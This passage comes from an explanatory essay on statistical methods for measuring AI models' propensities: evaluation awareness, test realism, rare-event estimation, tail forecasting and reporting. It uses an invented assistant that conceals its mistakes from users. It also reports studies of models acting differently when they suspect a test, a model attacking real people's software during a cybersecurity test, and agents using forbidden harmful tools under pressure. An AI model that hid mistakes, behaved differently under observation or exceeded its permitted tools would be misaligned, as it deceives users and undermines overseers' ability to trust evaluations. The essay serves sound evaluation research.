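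A model probably notices that it is being tested more often than it says so but less often than a detector can tell, so the detector's 98.9% to 100% doesn't mean that GPT-5.2 notices nearly every time. The detector was asked a direct question after reading the whole transcript, and it mostly relied on obvious signs, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file named `solution.py`. A model working on a task may never consider whether it is being tested, or it may notice and not mention it.

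Recognition biases a measured propensity if it is more common in tests than in use and if the model behaves differently because of it. Let $a$ be the share of answers in which the model recognizes a test, or wrongly believes it is in one. Then

$$\text{measured rate} - \text{rate in use} = (a_{\text{test}} - a_{\text{use}})\,(p_{\text{aware}} - p_{\text{unaware}})$$

In situation 9 of the invented data, the assistant concealed its mistake in 12 of 50 answers, or 24%. Suppose it recognized the test in 30 of those answers, and concealed the mistake in three of the 30 (10%) and in nine of the other 20 (45%). If it suspects a test in only 5% of conversations with real users, the concealment rate in deployment will be 43%. Collecting more answers to the same prompt would make the 24% estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to the deployment rate.

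Excluding the 30 answers that express suspicion would give 45%, which is close. But this works only if the assistant always writes down its suspicions and those answers are otherwise like the rest. A model may well be most suspicious when it is already considering something improper.

The UK AI Security Institute found that a model's awareness of being tested depends on the same features of a situation as its misbehavior does. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi and colleagues searched the models' written reasoning, where they could read it, for mentions of being in a test. Recent Claude models mentioned this most often. Goal conflicts and threats changed the odds of a mention by at most a factor of two. Oversight and the chance that an action would work had effects of similar size, although they had little effect on misbehavior.

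This makes the factors' effects on misbehavior harder to interpret. Adding a goal conflict might make a model more willing to misbehave and also more suspicious. If suspicion makes it cautious, the measured odds ratio for goal conflict is too low.

Recognizing a simulation can also raise a model's rate of bad behavior. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) simulated an incident in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5, during a cybersecurity test, tried to attack the software of real people who had nothing to do with the test. In the simulations, the model often stated that its targets were simulated and kept attacking. A model may do things in a simulation that it would avoid if it believed the situation was real, so a simulation could overstate the danger. Claude Opus 5.5 more often reasoned that someone might be testing its alignment,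 and it then generally held back, so its low attack rate may understate the danger. The team left GPT-6 Astra out of some comparisons because it recognized the simulation too often for them to trust the results.

But testers can't simply discount misbehavior by a model that thinks it is in a simulation, because in the original incident Mythos 5 said that real people were simulated. The institute's researchers therefore recommend counting such behavior as important evidence of a problem, which seems right when a model's belief that nothing is at stake is unreliable.

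### Making written tests more realistic

Developers still need constructed tests for situations that are too rare or too dangerous to find in ordinary traffic. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (September 2026), Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues tried to make Petri's improvised tests harder to recognize. At each turn, the auditor drafts four possible actions. A copy of the tested model criticizes each draft, the auditor revises it twice, and the copy picks the version that looks most like real use. For coding tasks, they also ran the tested model inside software that programmers actually use, such as Claude Code.

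They measured realism by showing the tested model one test transcript and one real transcript and asking which was more realistic.

| Tested model | Test chosen as more realistic, before | After revising the auditor's actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

A test that the model could not tell apart from real use would score 50%, so a large gap remains. Part of the gap comes from subject matter, because the real transcripts in this comparison were WildChat conversations, while Petri's scenarios often involve high stakes. To hold the task fixed, Ahlqvist and colleagues also had the auditor recreate 50 ordinary coding sessions from each session's first user message. The best score for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 still stayed below 20%.

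The more realistic tests raised the scores for concerning behavior in three of the models and lowered them in GPT-5.5, but they also changed the situations the models faced. Much of GPT-5.5's original score came from drastic acts, such as emailing a regulator, after it had found evidence of wrongdoing and could not reach a human. The revised tests dropped that setup. They also replaced blunt harmful requests with harm inside routine work, which Sonnet 4.6 was more likely to go along with. The score changes therefore reflect both lower awareness of being tested and a new set of contexts, so they are not enough to conclude that the three models had been hiding something.

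An experimenter could separate the two by keeping the request the same and changing only the cues that suggest a test. Even then, nobody can directly measure awareness that a model doesn't express, which Ahlqvist and colleagues call an unsolved problem. Replayed conversations partly avoid this problem, because the prompt up to the model's answer is real.

### The objection to evaluating the model alone

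Some researchers doubt that any evaluation of a model can establish how it will behave in use. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write the behavior of a deployed system as

$$B = f(M, S, C)$$

where $M$ is the model's weights, $S$ is everything built around the model (its prompt, memory, tools and user interface), and $C$ is the setting, including the users, the task and the oversight. Their example is a model that advises doctors. One hospital passes each question straight to the model and returns its first response. Another makes the model ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies before it recommends anything. When a doctor asks about a drug interaction, the two systems behave very differently, although the weights are identical. No test of $M$ alone could tell them apart.

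The argument is sound, but it rules out less than the title might suggest. The system prompt, tools and memory are all part of the prompt $x$, and the setting largely determines the prompt distribution $D$. An evaluation that runs the model with the hospital's own prompt and tools on a sample of its doctors' questions therefore also tests most of $S$ and part of $C$. Deployment simulation does this for ChatGPT. The objection applies fully to a score from one bare prompt, and to using results from ChatGPT to vouch for a hospital's system.

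Vishwarupe and colleagues also tested three models under four setups, one of which told the model to help users check its answers. Human coders rated how well the model did this in each of 180 transcripts, on a scale from 0 to 2. The instruction raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 0.42 to 2.00, while GPT-4o's stayed at 0.33. With only 15 transcripts for each model in each setup, the experiment could have missed smaller effects, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

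They take this as evidence that the gap can't be closed at the level of the model. It could equally be read as a fact about the models, since Claude followed the instruction and GPT-4o did not. Statistically, it is an interaction between $M$ and $S$, which an experimenter can measure by testing each model under several setups in a factorial experiment. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose something similar in calling for standard setups that every laboratory would use.

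Their stronger point is that none of the 16 benchmarks they examined measures whether an answer helps the user check it. In the invented example, a concealed mistake does little damage if the user can see the email log and a great deal if nobody can, but the rate of concealment would be the same in both cases. To claim that a system is safe in use, a developer has to study what people do with its answers. Simulating the model's next message can't show this, and neither can commercial data such as clicks and completed tasks, since a user who trusts a false answer may look satisfied.

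### What past traffic cannot cover

Old conversations show only how people used old products. If a new model can make payments or control a computer for hours, its predecessor's conversations contain few situations in which it could misuse those abilities. Users may also have stopped making requests that the old model handled badly, and will start again once they hear that the new one handles them better. Williams and colleagues add that world events, seasons and changes in privacy rules can all change the mix of conversations. Using the most recent conversations probably reduces the error from gradual shifts, but they can't show how people will use a tool that hasn't been released yet.

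Replaying only the next answer also leaves out how the new model responds to its own earlier mistakes and to users' reactions to them, because the old model wrote the earlier answers in each conversation. The preliminary finding that longer simulations didn't help concerns chat, and it may not apply to agents that work for hours.

Some behavior is also too rare to appear in a sample of this size. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure anything that happens less often than about once in 200,000 messages. Testers who oversample risky contexts have to correct for the oversampling when they estimate a rate.

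An experimenter can still put limits on how much a new use might change the average. Suppose the invented assistant will soon have access to customers' bank accounts, and this feature will make up 5% of use. The existing situations, in the 2% mix, would contribute 0.95 × 3.9%, or 3.7 points, to the average. If the experimenter knows nothing about how the assistant handles mistakes with bank accounts, the new feature could add anywhere from 0 to 5 points, so the overall propensity to conceal could be anywhere from 3.7% to 8.7%. Testing the assistant on written scenarios about bank accounts would narrow that range, though the 5% remains a guess until people start using the feature.

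## Estimating rare and worst-case behavior

Suppose the experimenter tests the invented assistant on 50 different mistakes with customers' bank accounts, takes one answer to each, and finds no concealment. An assistant that conceals 3% of such mistakes would still pass this test about one time in five.

### What a clean test rules out

If a behavior has probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent answers, the chance of never seeing it is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the rate:

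$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For 50 answers, the approximation gives a bound of 6%, and the exact bound is 5.8%. If bank accounts make up 5% of use, concealment there can therefore add at most about 0.3 percentage points to the assistant's overall propensity, compared with the 5 points the experimenter had to allow for before the test.

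Collecting ten times as many answers makes the upper bound on the rate of bad answers only ten times smaller. Sheahan and Carroll apply the bound to their 100,000 simulated answers and get about 0.003%. A product that handles a billion requests a day could stay within that bound and still give 30,000 bad answers daily.

The bound also requires independent answers from the distribution that the claim covers. In situation 1 of the invented data, the assistant concealed nothing in 50 answers to one prompt, so the 6% bound applies only to that prompt. Even if it had concealed nothing in all ten situations, it could still always conceal its mistake in as many as 26% of all situations, because failures may be concentrated in situations outside those ten. A bound of 0.6%, calculated as 3/500, would therefore be too low for a claim about all situations.

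Errors by the judge loosen the bound further. If the judge misses half of the bad answers, 3/n becomes 6/n. A search for behaviors that nobody has defined needs even more data, because a single odd answer is easy to overlook. In their study of deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues assumed their audit would detect a new kind of misbehavior once it appeared ten times, and allowed for up to ten new kinds. With about 700,000 real answers, they could rule out only new kinds that occur in more than about 0.003% of answers, which is roughly 20/n rather than 3/n.

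### Why the highest observed rate misleads

The highest rate observed in a test can be a poor estimate of the worst-case rate. It can be too low because the test may have left out the worst prompts, or too high because the highest observed rate is often inflated by chance in sampling.

Suppose 100 prompts all have a true rate of 5%, and the experimenter samples 20 answers to each. Any one prompt has a 1.6% chance of showing the behavior in four or more answers, which is an observed rate of at least 20%. The chance that at least one of the 100 prompts does so is

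$$1 - (1-0.016)^{100} \approx 0.8$$

The experimenter would then probably report a worst case of 20% or more when the true worst case is 5%.

The remedy is to sample fresh answers to the apparent worst prompt and report the rate in those answers alone. In this example, 200 fresh answers would show a rate near 5%, with a standard error of 1.5 points. Including the original 20 answers would bias the estimate upward, because the prompt was selected partly for the high rate they happened to show. Circular analysis goes wrong for the same reason. Retesting the top five or ten prompts also helps, since the true worst may have ranked fourth by chance.

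This affects the invented data less. Only about 6% of the variance between the ten observed rates comes from sampling, so a standard correction moves each rate 6% of the way toward the average of 10%. The estimate for situation 10 falls from 50% to 48%. In the example with 100 prompts, all of the variance comes from sampling, so the same correction would move the 20% rate all the way to 5%.

Fresh answers give no information about prompts the experimenter didn't try, and the maximum still depends on how many prompts were tried. An upper quantile avoids this dependence, as does the share of prompts whose rate exceeds a threshold, which Jones and colleagues call the behavior frequency. For example, two of the ten invented situations have observed rates above 20%, and that share should stay roughly the same if the experimenter adds more situations of the same kind.

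Both alternatives still need enough answers per prompt. On average, one or two of the 100 prompts with a true rate of 5% would appear to reach 20% by chance. Both alternatives also need enough prompts. A hundred prompts can give a reasonable estimate of the 90th percentile, but almost no direct evidence about the worst prompt in 100,000.

### Forecasting the upper tail

Jones and colleagues try to fill this gap by extrapolating from the highest rates in a small test to the highest rates in a much larger deployment. Their method has four steps:

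1. Draw test prompts from the distribution that the model will face, and estimate $p(x)$ for each one.
2. Convert each rate to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p(x))$, which rises as the rate rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find the fraction $S$ of test prompts that score at least as high, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of that fraction, $\ln S = a\psi + b$.
4. Extend the line to the fraction $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of prompts in deployment, and convert the score there back to a rate.

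The last step gives

$$\psi(n) = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad Q(n) = e^{-e^{-\psi(n)}}$$

where $Q(n)$ is the upper quantile that roughly predicts the highest rate among $n$ prompts.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws follows one of three families of distributions. In the Gumbel family, the fraction of draws above a high value falls exponentially as that value rises, so its logarithm falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues chose this family by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training, which is a reason to try the method but doesn't prove that it works.

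Suppose the experimenter tests the invented assistant in 1,000 new situations. The concealment rate is 0.1% at the boundary of the worst 1% of situations and 1% at the boundary of the worst 0.1%. Between these boundaries, the natural logarithm of the rate rises from −6.9 to −4.6, a third of the way to zero. If the straight-line trend continues, each tenfold increase in the number of situations moves the logarithm a third of the remaining distance to zero.

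| Number of situations (invented data) | Highest rate to expect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | Test |
| 1,000 | 1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 4.6% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 13% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 26% | Forecast |

Small errors in the measured rates cause much larger errors in the forecast. If the second rate had been 0.5% instead of 1%, a line through the two points would give 4% for 100,000 situations. If it had been 2%, the line would give 29%. Fitting ten points instead of two reduces this sensitivity, but all ten come from the top 1% of one test set.

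### How accurate the forecasts were

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest rate of harmful output for any single request among 10,000 to 90,000. They tested two versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 and the base models behind them. To save money, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence instead of sampling answers.

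When extrapolating from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the actual highest rate. Across all settings, 72% did, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. For both figures to be right, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. So the method is usually informative but occasionally fails badly, and a developer can't know in advance which forecasts will fail.

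Fitting a line to the highest scores worked better than fitting a bell curve to all of them. The bell curve had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the highest rate 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. Underestimates matter most for safety because they give a developer false confidence.

The results were better in a smaller experiment that sampled real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for useful instructions. Forecasts of the highest rate were off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with about 3 when assuming that deployment would be no worse than the test set. Part of the improvement is probably due to how failures were measured. With 100 to 500 answers per request, the researchers could detect only fairly common failures, which makes very large errors less likely.

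The evidence on dispositions is weaker. Jones and colleagues also wrote 100,000 system prompts for assistants with different jobs and personalities, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The tail fit's forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average. But the error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the bell curve, on questions where no system prompt in the test set had raised that probability above 50%. Those are the questions a developer would need to forecast. The tail fit was no better than the bell curve at forecasting averages over sets of ten questions.

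A low highest rate also doesn't guarantee a safe deployment. If each of $n$ prompts gets one answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1-p(x_i)\big)$$

If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one is 63%. Jones and colleagues found cases like this, where a deployment was likely to produce a harmful answer even though no single request was likely to.

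The method assumes that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. Attackers who learn from their failures and users who find new uses for a product both break this assumption. The forecasts also have no error ranges. The researchers tested them only up to about three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, but a product with billions of daily requests would need forecasts that reach several orders of magnitude further.

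A more basic difficulty is that the line can predict future failures only if they are more extreme cases of what the test has already begun to show. The fine-tuned models that Dubiński and colleagues studied behaved well on standard questions and badly when a system prompt asked for answers formatted as a Python string. If a test set contained no prompts like that, its ten highest rates would be unrelated to this behavior, and the line through them would not predict it.

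### Measuring rates too small to sample

The forecast needs a rate for every test prompt, but measuring a rate of 1 in 10,000 by ordinary sampling takes a great many answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* how much a small sample can miss. They gave five fairly small models 313 harmful requests, without trying to get around the models' safety training, and sampled 10,000 answers to each request.

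| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The right-hand column depends heavily on the judge. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, it will flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests even if the model never misbehaves. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes. For rare behavior, people should read the flagged answers, which are usually few enough for this to be practical.

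To measure such rates with fewer answers, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They sample from an altered version of the model that misbehaves more often, then weight each answer by how much more or less likely the original model was to give it:

$$\hat p(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P_{\text{original}}(o_i)}{P_{\text{altered}}(o_i)}\,B(o_i)$$

Suppose the invented assistant conceals its mistake in situation 1 once in 10,000 answers, and the altered version conceals it half the time. For simplicity, suppose there is only one way to conceal it. Each concealing answer then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. About 250 of 500 answers from the altered version conceal the mistake, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002/500, or 1 in 10,000, with a standard error under 5% of that rate. If we instead sampled 500 answers from the original assistant, there would be a 95% chance that none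 concealed the mistake.

Real answers can conceal a mistake in many ways, and the most common ways may differ between the altered model and the original. If the altered model almost never produces the kind of concealment that is most common in the original, most estimates will be too low, and a few will be far too high because one answer has an enormous weight.

In tests on harmful requests, sycophancy and made-up facts, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers to match the estimates from 10,000 direct samples. The test on harmful requests excluded those with no harmful answer in the direct samples, so it provides little evidence about the method's accuracy when the probability of a harmful answer is far below 1 in 10,000. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have.

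Angell and colleagues then used it to measure the effect of wording. A model wrote 25 ordinary rewordings of each request, and the estimated rate of harmful answers often varied by several orders of magnitude between wordings. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated rate was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. The 19% is the highest of 25 estimates, so it has the selection problem described above, but when the researchers sampled directly from rewordings with high estimates, they quickly got harmful answers. This effect is much larger than the one found in the studies of accuracy. Those studies took one answer per wording, so they could not have detected a change from one in a million to one in a thousand.

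They also tested whether rates on some requests predict the worst case on others, by randomly splitting 7,725 reworded requests into a test set (30%) and a deployment set (70%). The predictions were accurate, but the test was easy because each request had 25 rewordings, so nearly every request appeared in both sets, and the deployment set was little more than twice the size of the test set.

In an early study of small models, Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, found that importance sampling beat a method that extrapolated from the model's internal activity, and that both beat direct sampling. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts methods from statistical physics. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model,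 not the altered one, and repeatedly shift their samples toward partial answers that seem to be heading for the rare event. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), better estimates for individual prompts could be used as inputs to Jones and colleagues' forecasts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies those forecasts to agents and trains the agents so that their worst failures are easier to forecast. This helps with planning but doesn't by itself make the failures rarer.

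*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that requires only a model's answers, so it works on commercial models. The method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, if 10% of prompts lead to answers above a first level of severity, 10% of those reach a second level and 20% of those reach a third, the probability of reaching the third level is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.2%. Eshra and colleagues used as few as 200 evaluations to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, give extremely long answers. They drew their prompts from an artificial distribution built with a second language model, and the estimates changed substantially when they used a different model to build it. They describe the results as "controlled reference measures, not as estimates of deployment prevalence".

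### Sampling rare contexts on purpose

Reweighting also works for contexts, and here it needs no access to the model's internals. In stratified sampling, the experimenter divides use into contexts, samples each one separately, and weights the results by how common each context is:

$$\hat\mu = \sum_h w_h\,\hat p_h$$

Here $w_h$ is the share of use that falls in context $h$, and $\hat p_h$ is the observed rate there.

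Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves a context in which the model fails 1% of the time. A random sample of a million conversations would contain one such failure on average, and might well contain none. But 1,000 conversations sampled from that context would contain about ten. Multiplying the observed 1% by 1/10,000 gives an overall failure rate of one per million, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.8. A random sample would need about ten million conversations for an equally precise estimate.

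The overall estimate depends as much on the context's weight, meaning its share of all conversations, as on the rate of the behavior within that context. If the context makes up one conversation in 5,000 instead of one in 10,000, the estimate doubles. The experimenter can estimate the weight by classifying old conversations, without generating any new responses. A million of them would contain about 100 from this context, which is enough to estimate its share to within about 20%.

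This result is only one context's contribution to the overall rate. Suppose the experimenter also tests 1,000 conversations from the other 99.99% of use and finds no failures. By the 3/n rule, the failure rate in those conversations could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 per million, so the overall rate could be anywhere from about one to 3,000 per million. Stratified sampling gives precise estimates for the dangerous contexts the experimenter thought of, but doesn't show that there are no others.

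A catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. For future deployment simulations, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from contexts where they expect failures, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. This would improve the odds of observing such a failure if they guess the right contexts.

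### Rates under chosen stress

Many safety tests oversample difficult situations and don't weight the results to correct for it. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a safe tool and a harmful tool for each task, with instructions that warned against the harmful one. The safe tool always returned an error, so an agent could finish the task only by breaking the rules. As it worked, the agent received up to 12 messages that put it under increasing pressure, such as a shrinking deadline or the threat of replacement. The benchmark has 979 scenarios, each with six kinds of pressure.

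Under this treatment, the agents used the harmful tool in 46.9% of scenarios on average. The results page for Scale AI's *PropensityBench* lists 12 models from 2024 and 2025, with scores from 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The 46.9% isn't an estimate of how often agents misuse tools at work. In ordinary work, safe tools usually function, and nobody knows how often real agents face a permanent error combined with a dozen threatening messages. The scoring also counts a scenario as a failure if the agent uses the harmful tool even once in up to 156 interactions, so a constant 0.4% chance of using it per interaction would be enough to produce 46.9%.

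The number of chances to use the harmful tool also complicates the comparison between pressure and no pressure. Before the first pressure message, o3 used the tool in about 2.2% of scenarios. That round allowed up to 12 interactions, and the full test had 13 such rounds. If the rounds were independent and each had a 2.2% chance of misuse, o3 would have used the tool in about 25% of scenarios, which is more than its final score of 10.5%. The rounds aren't independent, since an agent that has resisted once in a scenario will probably resist again, so this doesn't show that pressure had no effect. Scale AI reports that misuse often came immediately after a pressure message, which suggests that the messages mattered. Running the same number of rounds with neutral messages would help separate the effect of pressure from the effect of having more chances.

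The score is also lower than the worst case. When Sehwag and colleagues gave the harmful tool a harmless-sounding name but kept its function and the warnings the same, the score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. The 15.8% was already measured at the highest level of pressure, so pressure alone did not produce the highest rate. Even 59.3% is an average over scenarios, some of which must have had higher rates.

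A model's rate of misbehavior on difficult prompts can overestimate or underestimate its rate in real use, so no fixed factor converts one into the other. Williams and colleagues report both rates for GPT-5.4. On OpenAI's collection of difficult prompts, the model produced disallowed sexual content in 6.7% of answers, about 60 times the rate of 0.11% in real ChatGPT conversations. It helped with nonviolent wrongdoing in 0.0% of answers to the difficult prompts, but in 11.4 of every 100,000 answers in real conversations.

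A stress test can still show that a failure is possible and compare models under identical conditions. If a retest confirms the failure rate on one of the test's prompts, the worst-case rate over any set containing that prompt is at least that high.

Testers can raise this limit by optimizing prompts to cause failures, which generally finds more of them than random sampling does. However, Eshra and colleagues point out that this search can show where and how a model fails but not how probable the prompts that cause these failures are. Jones and colleagues add that the search may find failures too rare to matter in practice, and may miss others because it covers the wrong kind of prompt or stops too early.

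The importance of the first error depends on who chooses the prompt. A failure that ordinary users would encounter once in a trillion conversations contributes almost nothing to the average propensity. But if an attacker can find the same prompt with a day's work, its rarity in ordinary use doesn't protect against the attack.

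## Reporting a disposition that varies

A company deciding whether to deploy the invented assistant needs to know how often its users will run into a concealed mistake. Its security team needs to know how high the rate goes when someone deliberately chooses a prompt to raise it. These rates can differ, so a report has to give several, with enough detail about the test for readers to see which one applies to them.

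### A complete short report

| Item | Entry (invented data) |
|---|---|
| Behavior | The assistant has made a mistake that it can recognize, the user asks what it did, and the answer conceals the mistake |
| Judge | One judge model with fixed instructions; nobody has checked its verdicts by hand |
| Prompts | Ten, written by the experimenter, one for each of ten situations; no paraphrases |
| Answers | 50 to each prompt, 500 in all, each from a fresh start |
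| Settings | Temperature 1, with the product's own system prompt and tools |
| Rates in situations 1 to 10 | 0, 0, 2, 2, 4, 4, 6, 8, 24 and 50% |
| Equal-weight average | 10%, with a standard error of 5.0 points if the ten situations are a sample from a larger population |
| Deployment-weighted average | 3.9%, if situations 9 and 10 each make up 1% of use and the other eight share the rest equally |
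| Worst prompt | Situation 10, at 50% (95% interval 37% to 63%, before allowing for its selection as the highest of ten) |

The list of ten rates is the most useful line. Readers whose use differs from the assumed mix can reweight the rates, which they couldn't do with an average alone. The entry for the judge lists a limitation. If the judge missed some of the concealment, the rates are too low, and collecting more answers wouldn't reveal the error.

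On these ten prompts, at these settings, the judge found concealment in 0% to 50% of answers, depending on the prompt, and 37 of the 50 concealed mistakes came from two situations. These data don't show that the assistant conceals one in ten of its mistakes from users, because the 10% figure assumes that users meet all ten situations equally often. They also don't show that it conceals a mistake at most half the time, because an eleventh prompt could have a higher rate, and the true rate in situation 10 may itself be above 50%.

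### An interval for ten skewed rates

The usual 95% interval for the equal-weight average, −1% to 21%, is symmetric, but the error is unlikely to be. Situation 10 contributes half of the 10% average. A new sample of ten situations would average around 5% if it had no situation that bad, and around 15% if it had two. Sample averages therefore bunch at the low end and spread out at the high end.

A bootstrap over prompts builds an interval from the observed rates without assuming a bell curve:

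1. Draw ten rates at random from the observed ten, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some situations appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Average the ten drawn rates.
3. Repeat this thousands of times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

For the invented data, this gives an interval of roughly 3% to 20%. The experimenter has to draw whole prompts, each with its 50 answers, because drawing from the 500 answers as if they were independent would again give the misleading interval of about 7% to 13%.

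The bootstrap can't produce a situation that the test didn't include. Suppose that in 5% of situations, the assistant conceals 90% of its mistakes. A test of ten situations would include none of these situations 60% of the time, and the bootstrap interval would then not reflect them.

A hierarchical model fills this gap with an assumption about how situations vary. In the mixed model that NIST recommends, each situation's log-odds is drawn from a bell curve, so the model allows for situations worse than any in the test. A rough version can be done on a calculator by adding half an answer to each count, so that the zeros have finite log-odds, and then averaging the log-odds. The average is −2.8, which is a rate of 5.6%, with an interval from 2% to 14%.

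However, 5.6% is the rate in the median situation. The average propensity is higher, because the few bad situations lie much further above the median than the good ones lie below it. To estimate the average, the experimenter has to average the rate over the whole bell curve, which requires its standard deviation. Ten situations are too few to estimate the standard deviation precisely, since its 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. Even with the center of the curve held fixed, the average could be anywhere from about 8% to 18%. A Bayesian prior would narrow this range, but the answer would then depend largely on the prior. With this few prompts, the report should give the bootstrap interval next to the full list of rates and note that both may miss the worst situations.

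### Comparing two models

Suppose a second invented assistant faces the same ten prompts, with 50 answers to each and the same judge.

| Situation (invented data) | First assistant | Second assistant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 2% | +2 |
| 2 | 0% | 4% | +4 |
| 3 | 2% | 4% | +2 |
| 4 | 2% | 6% | +4 |
| 5 | 4% | 6% | +2 |
| 6 | 4% | 8% | +4 |
| 7 | 6% | 8% | +2 |
| 8 | 8% | 10% | +2 |
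| 9 | 24% | 14% | −10 |
| 10 | 50% | 28% | −22 |
| **Average** | **10%** | **9%** | **−1** |

The experimenter should subtract one assistant's rate from the other's on each prompt and treat the ten differences as ten observations. The standard error of their mean is 2.7 points. It would have been 5.5 if the two assistants had faced different prompts with the same spread of rates. Even with pairing, the interval for the mean difference runs from −7 to +5 points, so the experimenter can't tell which assistant conceals less on average.

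The results do show that the two assistants behave differently. The second assistant's rate is 2.75 points higher on average in situations 1 to 8 and 16 points lower in situations 9 and 10. These differences are almost 19 points apart, with a standard error of about 6 from sampling alone, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap on these prompts. Two situations are too few to show that the second assistant does better in bad situations generally. Choosing situations 9 and 10 because the first assistant's rates were high there exaggerates the gap, but by less than two points.

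The ranking therefore depends on how often each situation comes up in use. With equal weights the second assistant looks slightly better, but with the deployment weights it conceals 6.3% of mistakes and the first conceals 3.9%. The two conceal mistakes at the same rate when situations 9 and 10 together make up about 15% of use. A report should include that crossover point so that buyers can compare it with their own use. Such reversals also occur with real models. In Lim and Neo's audits of coding agents, a different model had the highest rate for each of three temptations.

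Using the same judge for both assistants matters as much as using the same prompts. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of nine countries and the European Union, asks evaluators to always use the same scoring criteria and graders across models. It is more flexible about prompts, because a tester measuring the most a model can do may need to adapt the prompt to that model. This flexibility is risky when comparing propensities, because an experimenter who rewrites the prompts until each model misbehaves is comparing how well they rewrote the prompts for each model.

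### Reaching a preferred result

An analyst can report very different figures from the same 500 invented answers. To make the rate look low, they can report the median of 4%, or drop situation 10 as unrealistic and report an average of 5.6%. To make it look high, they can report "up to 50%", or assume that situations 9 and 10 make up 60% of use and report 23.5%. Each choice has some justification, and rewording the prompts or choosing a different judge could change the figure further.

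Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how much the choice of model and prompt can change a conclusion. They took 37 text-labeling tasks from social science, such as deciding whether a sentence from a British party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. They had 18 language models label the texts, using five to seven prompts per task. They tested 2,361 hypotheses, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They ran each test once with human labels and once with the labels from each combination of model and prompt, which they call a configuration.

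| Wrong conclusion | Share of relevant hypotheses where at least one configuration led to it |
|---|---|
| A significant difference where the human labels show none | 94.4% |
| No significant difference where the human labels show one | 98.1% |
| A significant difference in the opposite direction | 68.3% |

A judge of concealment is used in the same way as the models in these experiments, which were not about dispositions. The judge labels texts, and the experimenter then tests whether one label is more common in one group of texts than in another.

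The first two percentages are high partly because 18 models and at least five prompts give an analyst 90 or more configurations to choose from. If each one independently had a 5% chance of producing a false difference, at least one would do so 99% of the time. When Baumann and colleagues allowed only the seven best models, the first two figures fell to 69.7% and 68.1%. A real but borderline difference can also easily lose significance under a different configuration. Reversals are harder to explain by the number of configurations, because they require the labels to be systematically wrong.

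An honest analyst who picks one configuration can also reach a wrong conclusion. Baumann and colleagues put this risk at 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest. Their measure averages the rate of false differences with the rate of missed or reversed ones. Labels assigned at random score 53%, so the smallest models did barely better than chance. Some disagreement near the significance threshold would probably remain if a second group of people did the labeling, because the human result is also an estimate.

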